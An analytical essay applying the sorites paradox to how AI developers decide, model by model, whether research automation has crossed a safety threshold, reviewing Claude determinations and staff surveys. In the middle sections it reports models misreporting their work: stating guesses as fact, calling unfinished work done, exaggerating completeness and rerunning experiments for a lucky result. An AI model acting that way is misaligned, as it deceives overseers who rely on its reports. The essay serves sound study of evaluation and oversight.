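# The sorites problem in judging, model by model, whether AI research automation has crossed a threshold

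## The sorites argument and threshold review of AI models

Several companies that build advanced AI models have promised stronger safeguards once a model can automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and they check each new model against that threshold. Each model tends to improve only somewhat on the last, and the threshold is defined by phrases like "fully substitute" and "dramatic acceleration", which have no exact boundary. This recreates the sorites paradox, a puzzle about vague words that dates from the fourth century BC. If no single release takes models from below the threshold to above it, then it seems that no number of releases can. A reviewer who reasons this way will never report a crossing, however capable the models become.

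### The heap argument

The sorites argument takes its name from *soros*, the Greek word for heap, and scholars usually credit the philosopher Eubulides with the first version. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not; if two do not, then three do not; and so on, so by this reasoning a million grains do not make a heap either. The argument also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap.

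Stated generally, the argument needs a property F and a numbered row of cases:

- F fails of case 0.
- For every n, if F fails of case n, it fails of case n+1.
- So F fails of case N, however large N is.

The argument is valid. When n is 0, the general premise is that if F is false of case 0, it is false of case 1. F is false of case 0, so it is false of case 1. When n is 1, the same reasoning shows that F is false of case 2, and N such steps lead to the conclusion. Each step uses only the rule that "A" and "if A then B" together imply "B", so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise or the logic.

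Philosophers call such a row of cases a sorites series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) lists three conditions for one. The cases run along a dimension that decides whether F applies, as the number of grains does for heaps; neighbouring cases differ slightly or not discernibly; and F fails at one end and holds at the other. The premise that the verdict on each case also holds for its neighbour is called the tolerance premise, after a term from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Wright's *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975) defines a word as tolerant along some dimension if a large enough change along it can stop the word from applying, while some smaller change never affects whether it applies. This definition already contains the problem, because enough of the small changes add up to the large one.

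The tolerance premise seems the obvious one to reject. The logician George Boolos pointed out that it is absurd on its face, because it directly implies that if a single grain is not a heap, then neither are a million. In classical logic, however, rejecting the premise means accepting that there is some n at which F fails while F holds at n+1, so that adding one grain turns a non-heap into a heap. Most people find that as hard to believe as the conclusion they were trying to avoid.

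### Safety frameworks and determinations

A safety framework is an AI developer's protocol for testing its models for severe risks and adding protections in response. METR, the evaluation group that introduced the idea in 2023, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds protections. Automated AI research is among the most common concerns behind these thresholds, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

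Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways of reaching its research-automation threshold. Either Anthropic's Claude models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress runs at double its expected rate for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic singles out AI research because speeding it up could bring on every other danger in the policy very quickly.

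OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a lower threshold, High, and an upper threshold, Critical. A model reaches High for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so these definitions may change.

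A determination is a developer's published verdict on whether a given model crosses a threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests on each covered model, with a chosen score on each test that counts as a warning sign. The internal Safety Advisory Group then reads the results and can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study. It bases its decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not on the scores alone. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the assessment, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether it is adequate. Anthropic publishes its verdicts in system cards, which accompany individual models, and in Risk Reports, which cover its models together every three to six months.

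Determinations are typically short. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, for example, reports that the Safety Advisory Group found both models below High in all three categories the company tracks, including self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This shows that a step-by-step review can find that a model has crossed a threshold, although the finding did not concern research automation. It is less clear how a developer should tell that a model has crossed. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, lists this as an open question in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

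### The argument with models as the cases

Let F now be "crosses the research-automation threshold", and let the cases be successive models.

- A model too weak to write a working program does not cross the threshold.
- For every n, if model n does not cross it, model n+1 does not cross it.
- So model N does not cross it, even if model N could do the work of every researcher at the company for less than their salaries.

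The conclusion contradicts Anthropic's definition outright, so something has gone wrong, exactly as with the wheat.

The sorites argument fits model releases imperfectly, because a heap has a million similar grains, whereas a developer makes few releases and the steps between them vary in size. Suppose a reviewer is sure that one of the next ten models will be the first to cross the threshold. The chances for the ten steps must add up to one, so at least one step has a chance of a tenth or more of being the crossing. With grains of wheat, the corresponding chance is so small that people round it down to zero, and some philosophers hold that this rounding is the whole source of the paradox. A reviewer cannot justifiably round a tenth down to zero, so the tolerance premise is weaker for major releases than for heaps. The premise is more plausible when the steps are smaller, as they often are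 in AI development. OpenAI's framework, for example, also covers checkpoints taken during training, incremental updates and smaller models made from larger ones.

AI models also have no single scale like the number of grains in a heap. One model may write better code than its predecessor but choose worse experiments, and then it is unclear which of the two is further along in the series.

### Comparison, significance and classification

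When the previous model was judged to be below the threshold, a reviewer can easily confuse three claims about the new one: that it is close to the previous model, that the gain is too small to matter, and that it is also below the threshold.

Two models can be very similar and still lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so their closeness does not establish whether either has crossed it. Each model in a series can also be close to the one before it while the last is far from the first.

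The claim that a gain is "too small to matter" is incomplete until the reviewer says what it is too small to affect. The reviewer may mean that the new model adds little danger, which may be true even of a model that has just crossed the threshold. If the reviewer means instead that the gain is too small to change the verdict, that claim needs its own defence.

A reviewer can safely classify a new model as "also below the line" after testing it afresh against the definition and finding that it falls short. The paradox arises only if the reviewer accepts the tolerance premise, that whenever one model is below the line, the next one is too. If the first model is below the line, this premise leads to the absurd conclusion that every later model is as well, however capable. A reviewer who only compares models, or only judges that a new one adds little danger, is not committed to that conclusion.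 The philosopher Diana Raffman has suggested that people find the tolerance premise convincing because they mistake it for a different and true claim, that two neighbouring cases deserve the same verdict when someone considers them together as a pair. That claim implies nothing about how to classify a model considered by itself.

Few reviewers would accept the general premise if they saw it written down, but they can still end up acting on it. Philosophers call it a "forced march" when a person judges the series case by case and, finding no good reason to change the answer at any step, repeats it to the end.

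Under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, a model that the company distils or fine-tunes from one already judged below High will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This is reasonable for a single derived model, but if OpenAI applied it along a chain of them, comparing each only with its parent, it would be using the tolerance premise as a working rule. Anthropic uses a comparison to decide when a model needs further analysis. It promises to publish an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. A model that has not had such an analysis does not raise the baseline, so small gains over the older models add up until they count as significant. The analysts must then still decide how to classify the model.

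Wright gave the best argument in this setting for tolerance, the principle that a small gain should not change the verdict. His example was "child". Adults have duties that children lack, and he thought it would be irrational and unfair to base such a large difference in treatment on a single heartbeat's difference in age. Where the law has to do so, as with the voting age, it leaves a sense of "artificiality and absurdity". A research-automation threshold has the same structure. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at Critical triggers a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, while a model just below Critical does not.

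The argument is somewhat weaker for models than for children, because unfairness is a wrong done to someone, and nobody is wronged when one model gets tighter security than a nearly identical one. It can still be objected that so small a difference doesn't justify so large a burden, but a developer can weaken this objection by increasing the duties in steps. Anthropic says that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures may be sensible.

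Wright also considered a more basic objection, that a blurred boundary need not be a tolerant one. If two neighbouring states have failed to agree on where their frontier runs, a single pace towards the other country may still take a traveller out of the first. Similarly, a policy without an exact line contains no instruction to repeat the last verdict. Wright rejected this reading for words like "child" because he thought their tolerance came from what they are used for, not from an unfinished definition. He concluded that speakers cannot simply be following the rules they would give for such words on reflection, since those rules are inconsistent and speakers mostly use the words consistently. For a threshold that a company wrote down recently and can rewrite next month, the unsettled frontier seems a much better comparison than Wright's account of "child".

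### What vagueness is not

Some doubts about a threshold come from ambiguity, where a phrase has two distinct meanings, rather than from vagueness. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged both readings in its log of changes to the policy and explained that version 3.1 keeps only the one about capabilities. An author can fix an ambiguity in this way, by stating which meaning was intended.

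Measurement error is a separate problem. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later draw out more. A model could therefore be clearly above the High threshold for self-improvement and still score below it. In that case, whether the model has crossed the threshold has a definite answer that the tests missed, and better tests can help find it.

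Gathering more evidence or clarifying which meaning was intended does not resolve vagueness. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Suppose the company measures its progress perfectly and the faster pace holds for ten weeks. It would still be unclear whether ten weeks counts as "several months", even though no fact is missing and the phrase has only one meaning. A 2026 forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes a related complaint about the framework's other sign of Critical, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The post finds no adequate criterion for identifying such an agent.

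The ten weeks are a borderline case, meaning that the words neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes borderline cases that are relative to a method from those that are absolute. A boy may be borderline obese when judged by eye, but not once his mother has calculated his body mass index. No inquiry could settle an absolute borderline case. A reviewer may not know which kind they are facing, which is a reason to keep testing for a while before concluding that the wording is at fault.

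A middle verdict for borderline models, between "below" and "crossed", would have edges too. Twilight lies between day and night, but there is no clear moment at which it begins, so there are borderline cases of being borderline. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, though some, including Wright in his later work, think it is an illusion. If it is real, a middle verdict replaces one blurred boundary with two. OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal determination. This gives useful extra time, but someone still has to decide when a crossing appears likely.

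### Responses to the paradox

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries, but we cannot know where they are. On this view, the tolerance premise is false and ordinary logic needs no revision. One grain does complete the heap, and one model is the first to cross the threshold, although no reviewer could know which one. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, explains this ignorance by saying that knowledge needs a margin for error, so we cannot know which side of the boundary a case is on when it is too close. People find it hard to accept that anything could fix such an exact boundary for a vague word. Epistemicists reply that a community's overall usage fixes it, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace.

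Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine among others, attribute vagueness to language rather than to gaps in our knowledge. A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. So "this model crosses the threshold" can lack a truth value, while "either it crosses or it does not" is true on any sharpening. Every sharpening also makes some model the first to cross, so "some model is the first to cross" is true. Oddly, though, it may not be true of any particular model that it was the first. Critics object that supervaluationists thereby assert a sharp boundary and then withdraw the claim.

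A stipulated cut-off is an exact line that someone adopts by decision, without claiming that it marks a natural break. It replaces the old word with a new one more than it solves the puzzle about the old one. An ordinary speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending to, but a legislature can adopt that line for its own purposes, and a company can do the same in its own policy. Critics can then call the line clumsy, too high or easy to game, but not false. Wright's complaint about artificiality fully applies to such a line, as does his observation that some vague words would lose their use if they had sharp boundaries.

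Two other kinds of theory have many defenders. Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, so each step of the argument is almost completely true, but the tiny shortfalls add up to a false conclusion. Contextualists hold that the boundary of a vague word shifts with the situation in which people use it, so it never falls between the two neighbouring cases they are comparing.

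## Anthropic's verdicts on research automation, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos 5.2

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic judged successive leading Claude models against its research-automation threshold and found that none had crossed it. The models improved a great deal while the verdict stayed the same. A sorites argument and careful testing of models that all fall short would both produce this pattern, so the reasons for the verdicts matter more than the verdicts themselves.

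### The determinations in order

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, when its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, and judged that the danger from automated research did not yet apply. The system card for Opus 4.6 followed an older version of Anthropic's policy, which had a threshold for fully automating entry-level research work. Anthropic's verdicts have therefore taken their present form only since the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview.

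Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated April 7, called the model significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. It still concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

A model crosses the threshold if it either replaces the research staff or doubles progress. The main ground for Anthropic's verdict was that Mythos Preview, which its staff had used heavily in their daily work, did not seem close to being able to do the jobs of research scientists and research engineers, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic called this a "qualitative judgment" by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and observing how research was going. The company admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this, because the model did very well on any task precise enough to serve as a formal test.

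Anthropic offered three examples of failures instead. In one, a user found four factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, some of them after asking it to check its facts. In another, the model gave two confident but contradictory accounts of how Anthropic's own programming interface works, when a single test request would have settled the question. In the third, the model finished speeding up some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement.

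Anthropic had to explain why progress had sped up enough to put Mythos Preview above the trend of its earlier models. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them make those advances. Some early users inside the company had also claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified.

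The next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, were less capable than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic cleared them on the basis of the Mythos Preview verdict. It could not do the same for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, dated June 9, states that the determination did not "rest on a bound inherited from a more capable prior model" and that the company evaluated the threshold directly. Anthropic reached the same conclusion as for Mythos Preview, on the same grounds: the model was not close to replacing research staff, and there was no sustained doubling of progress that the company could attribute to AI. By its internal measures, AI's help was "well short of" such a doubling.

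The evidence of failures was more systematic than in April. Anthropic used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it was not. It once declared a new software release healthy after looking for only one kind of error, then undercounted the errors by a factor of 20 after the resulting incident came to light. METR also tested a pre-release version and thought the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. But METR's tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

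In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the verdict and both grounds, and rated the model as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research. Anthropic argued that staff would have taken up Opus 5 more eagerly if it had been a bigger practical advance than its small margin over Mythos 5 suggested. In June, Anthropic had described the help from AI as "well short of" a doubling of progress, but in July it wrote only "short of" in an almost identical sentence. The change may be no more than an edit, but it fits what Anthropic reported three weeks later.

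The August Risk Report rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than earlier reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, attributes the lower confidence to models having reached the top of the company's most concrete tests and to early signs of possible acceleration. Anthropic judged that internal use of recent models had been a key factor in keeping up its current rate of progress, but it saw no clear signs of a dramatic increase beyond that rate.

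Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, "for the same two reasons" as Mythos 5. Anthropic called its research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5, or slightly stronger. The model still had many weaknesses compared with human researchers, such as exaggerating how complete its work was, but Anthropic found them less severe than those of some earlier models. METR again thought full automation of multi-week projects was unlikely. The model's results in a contest to train a small language model quickly impressed METR, which considered them consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills that matter for AI research. The model remained below expert level on tasks that depend more on judgment and open-ended reasoning. METR noted that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold.

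### Whether the reasoning is soritical

A critic could fairly argue from Anthropic's own wording that its verdicts look like a forced march. In all four cards from April to September, the company said the model "does not seem close" to being able to substitute for its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". It cleared Mythos 5 on the same grounds as Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 on the same grounds as Mythos 5. It also described most of the steps as small: Mythos 5 was modestly above Mythos Preview, Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.1 was comparable to both or slightly stronger.

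But Anthropic can repeat a reason without inferring the new verdict from the old one. Judging that a model cannot replace the research staff means comparing it with the staff, not with the previous model. If a future model could replace them all, the people working with it every day would have good evidence of this, even if it were only slightly better than its predecessor. The condition about doubled progress also has a fixed standard, although Anthropic's evidence for it includes comparisons with the trend of earlier models.

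Anthropic has since added another fixed standard, which a reviewer who relied on the tolerance premise would not need. In an internal test called CoBench, a model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a real problem that Anthropic's engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and it counted Mythos 5.1's score as further evidence that the model could not replace them.

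The verdicts on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did rest on an earlier verdict, but in a harmless way. The two rules are easy to confuse:

- Tolerance: if a model is below the threshold, a slightly *more* capable model is also below it.
- Inheritance: if a model is below the threshold, a *less* capable model is also below it.

Inheritance follows from what a threshold is. It never extends a verdict to a stronger model, so it cannot generate the paradox. Anthropic could likewise have relied on inheritance for Claude Sonnet 5, which does not advance the company's capability frontier, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

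Inheritance can go wrong in two ways. First, it assumes a single scale of capability, which AI models lack. Opus 5, for instance, sped up a hard training task by about 14 times, compared with about 8 for Mythos 5, but did worse at writing a compiler. A model that is weaker overall could be stronger in the skills that research needs. Second, "comparable" covers models that are slightly better as well as slightly worse. If Anthropic had cleared Opus 5 only because it was comparable to Mythos 5, and then Mythos 5.1 only because it was comparable to Opus 5, it would in effect have been using the tolerance premise. But it did not rely on comparability alone, since it reported that its own researchers used each model heavily.

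Drift in the standard itself is harder to rule out. The Responsible Scaling Officer has no stated measure of what counts as "close" to replacing a researcher. Someone who judged Mythos 5 "not close" may well say the same of a slightly better model, even while sincerely trying to apply the definition. Published examples would let outsiders check for this. Anthropic printed three in April and five in June, along with counts of how often each kind of failure occurred, but the July card has no section of examples, and in September Anthropic described the failures of Mythos 5.1 in general terms without quoting any. The published reasoning is therefore not soritical in form, but it depends most on the part that outsiders are least able to check.

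"Not close" is a stronger claim than "below the threshold" because it implies a margin, so a model should stop being "not close" some time before it crosses the threshold. If Anthropic ever drops the phrase while keeping the verdict, that would be a useful warning. But "close" is also vague, so a reviewer could keep using the phrase for too long, just as they could with the verdict.

The condition about progress also involves a delay, which would exist even if every word were precise. Anthropic pointed out in April that a new model's capabilities reflect the work that went into building it, so they can only be evidence of how much *earlier* models helped. Mythos Preview's contribution to its successors was not yet visible. In September the company added that its internal indicators also lag and that it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration. The first model to double the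 pace of progress would therefore probably pass this part of the review at release, and the evidence against it would arrive months later.

### The clause on "significantly more capable" models

One rule in Anthropic's policy does depend on comparing models. Anthropic promises an extra analysis for any model "significantly more capable" than all those already analysed in public. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8 and was still current when the Mythos 5.1 card came out, expressly counts system cards as analyses, along with Risk Reports and "other public artifact[s]".

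When Anthropic quoted the rule in the April card, the comparison was with the models in the last Risk Report. By June, it was with every model with a public analysis. The change probably came in May with version 3.3, which Anthropic described as refining its approach to updates between Risk Reports.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose capability has a single score, a gain of 5 points or more counts as significant, and each new model scores 3 points higher than the one before. The last Risk Report covered model A, and every later model comes out with a system card that analyses its risks.

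| Model | Score | Gain over the best model in the last Risk Report | Gain over the best model with any public analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | – | – |
| B | 103 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 106 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 109 | 9 | 3 |
| E | 112 | 12 | 3 |

Models C, D and E all need an analysis under the older wording but not under the current one, because each card moves the baseline up to the model it describes. Model E is 12 points above model A, more than twice the significant gain, yet the current wording has not required an analysis at any step. Models could keep improving by 3 points at a time indefinitely without ever needing one.

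The reset comes from the cards as well as the wording. If Anthropic published an analysis only when the rule required one, model B would not get one and the baseline would stay at 100. Model C, 6 points above that baseline, would then need an analysis, which would move the baseline to 106. Model E would be the next to need one.

A reset of this kind may have happened in practice. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, so it needed an analysis. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were each only modestly better than the best model before them, or about level with it, and it is doubtful that the current clause required an analysis of any of them. Anthropic later released Claude Opus 5.5 and, in November, Claude Mythos 5.2. If the clause still read the same way, Mythos 5.2 had to be significantly more capable than Mythos 5.1, not just than Opus 4.6 or Mythos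 Preview, for the requirement to apply.

This matters less than it might seem, because the baseline moves only when Anthropic has published an analysis. In the example, models B to E have all had one, so readers can look up their risks. The clause also determines only when Anthropic must give the public an explanation, not whether a model has crossed the threshold. In 2026 the company has continued to publish explanations whether or not the clause required them.

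The clause sets no standard for the analyses that move the baseline, so a few paragraphs in a system card would move it as far as a long study. It also refers to analyses of chemical and biological weapons, misalignment "or" automated research, so, read literally, a card about weapons alone would raise the baseline for research automation too. Anthropic says it may omit the most laborious investigations for models that do not push the frontier. A developer under pressure could shorten its cards a little with each release, and the rule would never require a fuller one.

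### Risk Reports on a fixed schedule

Risk Reports counter this problem because Anthropic has to publish them every three to six months, even if its models have barely improved. Each report must cover all models publicly released as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each danger, the company has to state how much risk remains after its safeguards and whether it believes it has crossed the threshold.

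In the invented example, a Risk Report published after model E would have to cover all 12 points of progress at once. The real reports were also several releases apart. Between the February report and July 15, the August report's cutoff date, Anthropic published cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. A reviewer looking back over five releases would find it harder to conclude that little had changed since the last report.

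A joint assessment also suits the question about progress better. If AI doubles the pace of research, the speedup will probably come from many models and tools that staff use together, and it may not be attributable to any single model. Anthropic treats its internal measures of acceleration as evidence about the overall course of its research more than about individual releases.

The August report gives some support to this view. In its conclusions on Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in July, Anthropic did not repeat or update its April statement about confidence. It expressed lower confidence when it assessed its models together. The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of these periodic reports but, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, came to think they revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

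The August report also disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that it was more capable than Mythos 5. A system that covered only public releases would have missed it. But if the discussion of Model 2 counts as a public analysis of its risks, Model 2 raises the baseline for the "significantly more capable" clause. Anthropic could then release the strongest model ever available to the public without triggering the clause, because a stronger one already exists inside the company.

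Risk Reports also have limits. The August report came about six months after the February one, about the longest gap allowed, and models improved a lot in that time. Anthropic also redacts many of the leading indicators of acceleration from the public version because it considers them sensitive.

Outside review could make up for the redactions, but the policy requires a full review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has already found to cross the research-automation threshold. If Anthropic finds that a model falls short of the threshold, nobody outside the company has to check that finding, though Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can ask for a review at any time.

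Anthropic has done more than it had to. METR (2026) reviewed the research-automation section of the February report, both as first received and in light of changes it expected Anthropic to make. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a non-public document that included an internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for acceleration. METR published the reviews in May, after Mythos Preview had replaced Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's most capable model.

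### Claude's share of the research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The increase is still very large, and Anthropic's verdict did not change during those six months.

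It was also gradual, averaging a little over four percentage points a month. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar progression over a longer period. Staff first wrote all their own code, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that write and edit whole files. No stage in this history is obviously the point where AI took over the research.

The 26% figure is consistent with the verdicts. The replacement condition covers the *entire* research staff, so a model that leads a quarter of the work under supervision is far from meeting it. Taken literally, the condition remains unmet as long as there is one researcher Claude could not replace. This makes it less vague than it first appears, but only because it puts the threshold at the extreme end of the series.

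A rough calculation helps with the condition about progress. Suppose human researchers lead as much work as before and Claude's 26% comes on top. Total output is then 100/74, or about 1.35 times, what it would otherwise be. For output to double, Claude would have to lead half of all the work. The calculation may understate the effect of AI, because Claude also helps with work that humans lead. But doubling research output does not double the pace of progress, since experiments also need computing power and good ideas get harder to find.

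Anthropic thinks this gap is wide. In April it estimated that researchers would need roughly ten times the productivity uplift they were then reporting before overall progress doubled. If that is right, Claude could lead well over half of Anthropic's research without meeting either condition, and the company could keep issuing the same verdict for some time without reasoning badly. Readers could then infer little from the verdict about how much of the research AI was doing, because the threshold would be so far away.

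## Staff surveys on whether Claude could replace a junior researcher

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, its policy still had the older, lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of a junior researcher. Opus 4.6 did too well on the company's automated tests for Anthropic to use them to rule out that it had crossed the threshold, so the company based its February verdict primarily on the opinions of 16 employees.

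### Sixteen answers about Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6, given better tools and scaffolding, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Scaffolding is the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said Opus 4.6 could already do the job.

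Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had "an easier or different threshold" in mind or became more pessimistic when they reconsidered, and that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

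That was slightly wrong, because one of the five never directly answered the question, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result after follow-up was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. Of its two reviews, METR recommends the one covering the uncorrected report.

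Anthropic had not decided in advance how many affirmative answers would count as a crossing. It said only that it would broadly expect a model at the threshold to get "many", from staff in most or all of its technical areas. It is unclear whether five out of 16, nearly a third, counts as many. The survey was meant to help Anthropic judge a vague threshold, but the standard for interpreting the survey was also vague.

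The company acknowledged that it was in a "gray zone" and that its case for Opus 4.6 falling short of the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model. It also published the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, so that compliance would not depend on such a subjective judgment. This was a sensible way to handle a borderline case, but a developer can only do it when the extra requirement is easy enough to meet early.

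### METR's criticisms

The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each thought there was a 45% chance would have produced the same result as fifteen who each thought there was no chance. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. The blogger thezvi similarly objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that someone who gives a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold has not ruled it out.

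A coarse question is especially unsuitable for a series of models. Suppose every employee's estimate is 5% for one model, then 20%, 35% and 48% for the next three. Every employee would answer "unlikely" in all four surveys, and Anthropic would see no sign of the change until the fifth.

METR also thought the survey's framing might have encouraged low answers. The title named ASL-4, the stricter tier of safeguards at stake, and the first line described the survey as one of the main inputs into deciding whether that tier applied. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

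METR treated the follow-up conversations as a minor problem. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than on a form, but METR read summaries of the exchanges and saw no reason to suspect strong pressure. thezvi was more suspicious and wondered whether the five had in effect been reminded how important it was not to say yes.

Even without pressure, Anthropic's procedure could only lower the count. Suppose six people had misread the question, and three wrongly answered "likely" while three wrongly answered "unlikely". By contacting only the first group, Anthropic would correct three errors and miss the other three. It could have avoided this by contacting everyone, or a random few from each side.

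METR was more concerned about whether staff can judge such things at all. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. METR especially doubted that people could judge how much a model they had not used for long might improve with better scaffolding.

A further criticism would apply even to a perfect survey. METR thought progress could speed up enormously without AI replacing researchers, if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans still chose the direction of the research.

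METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was substantially automating any risky field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Much of the outside evidence came after the release, so Anthropic could not have used it in February.

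### Eighteen answers about Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already take over the job of a junior scientist or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could do so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had in February, but it did not hold one this time. The February conversations involved only five people and a weaker model, so they provide little support for that guess.

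Anthropic had less need to settle whether its model could replace a junior researcher in April, because its policy had changed. A model now crossed the threshold if it could either replace the entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Even 18 answers of "already possible" would not have shown that Mythos Preview could replace the entire staff. A clear "no" would still have been useful, since a model that cannot replace junior researchers cannot replace everyone.

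The first answers in the two surveys were similar, at five of 16 (31%) and five of 18 (28%), although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. Staff may have raised their standard as the models improved. But samples this small could easily hide a large change in opinion. If the 16 had been a random sample, their answers would be compatible with anywhere from about 15% to about 55% of staff holding that view.

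The choice of respondents also affects the result. In February, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, whereas its earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of its models. Heavy users know a model's abilities better, but their work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic did not describe how it chose the 18 people it surveyed in April.

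### Vagueness, ambiguity or poor calibration

Some respondents to the February survey turned out to have a different threshold in mind, which is direct evidence that the survey was ambiguous. Anthropic stressed that automating an entry-level researcher's work means more than doing most of their short tasks, but a respondent could easily have been thinking of the short tasks. People were also answering about their own domain, so someone who writes routine infrastructure code and someone who designs experiments could give opposite answers and both be right.

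Poor calibration probably played a part too. Staff also estimated how much more they got done with Opus 4.6, and their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. These answers were numbers, so a blurred boundary can't explain the spread. Either the model helps some people far more than others, or some of them were bad at estimating. Forecasting three months ahead is harder still, because it also requires predicting improvements in scaffolding.

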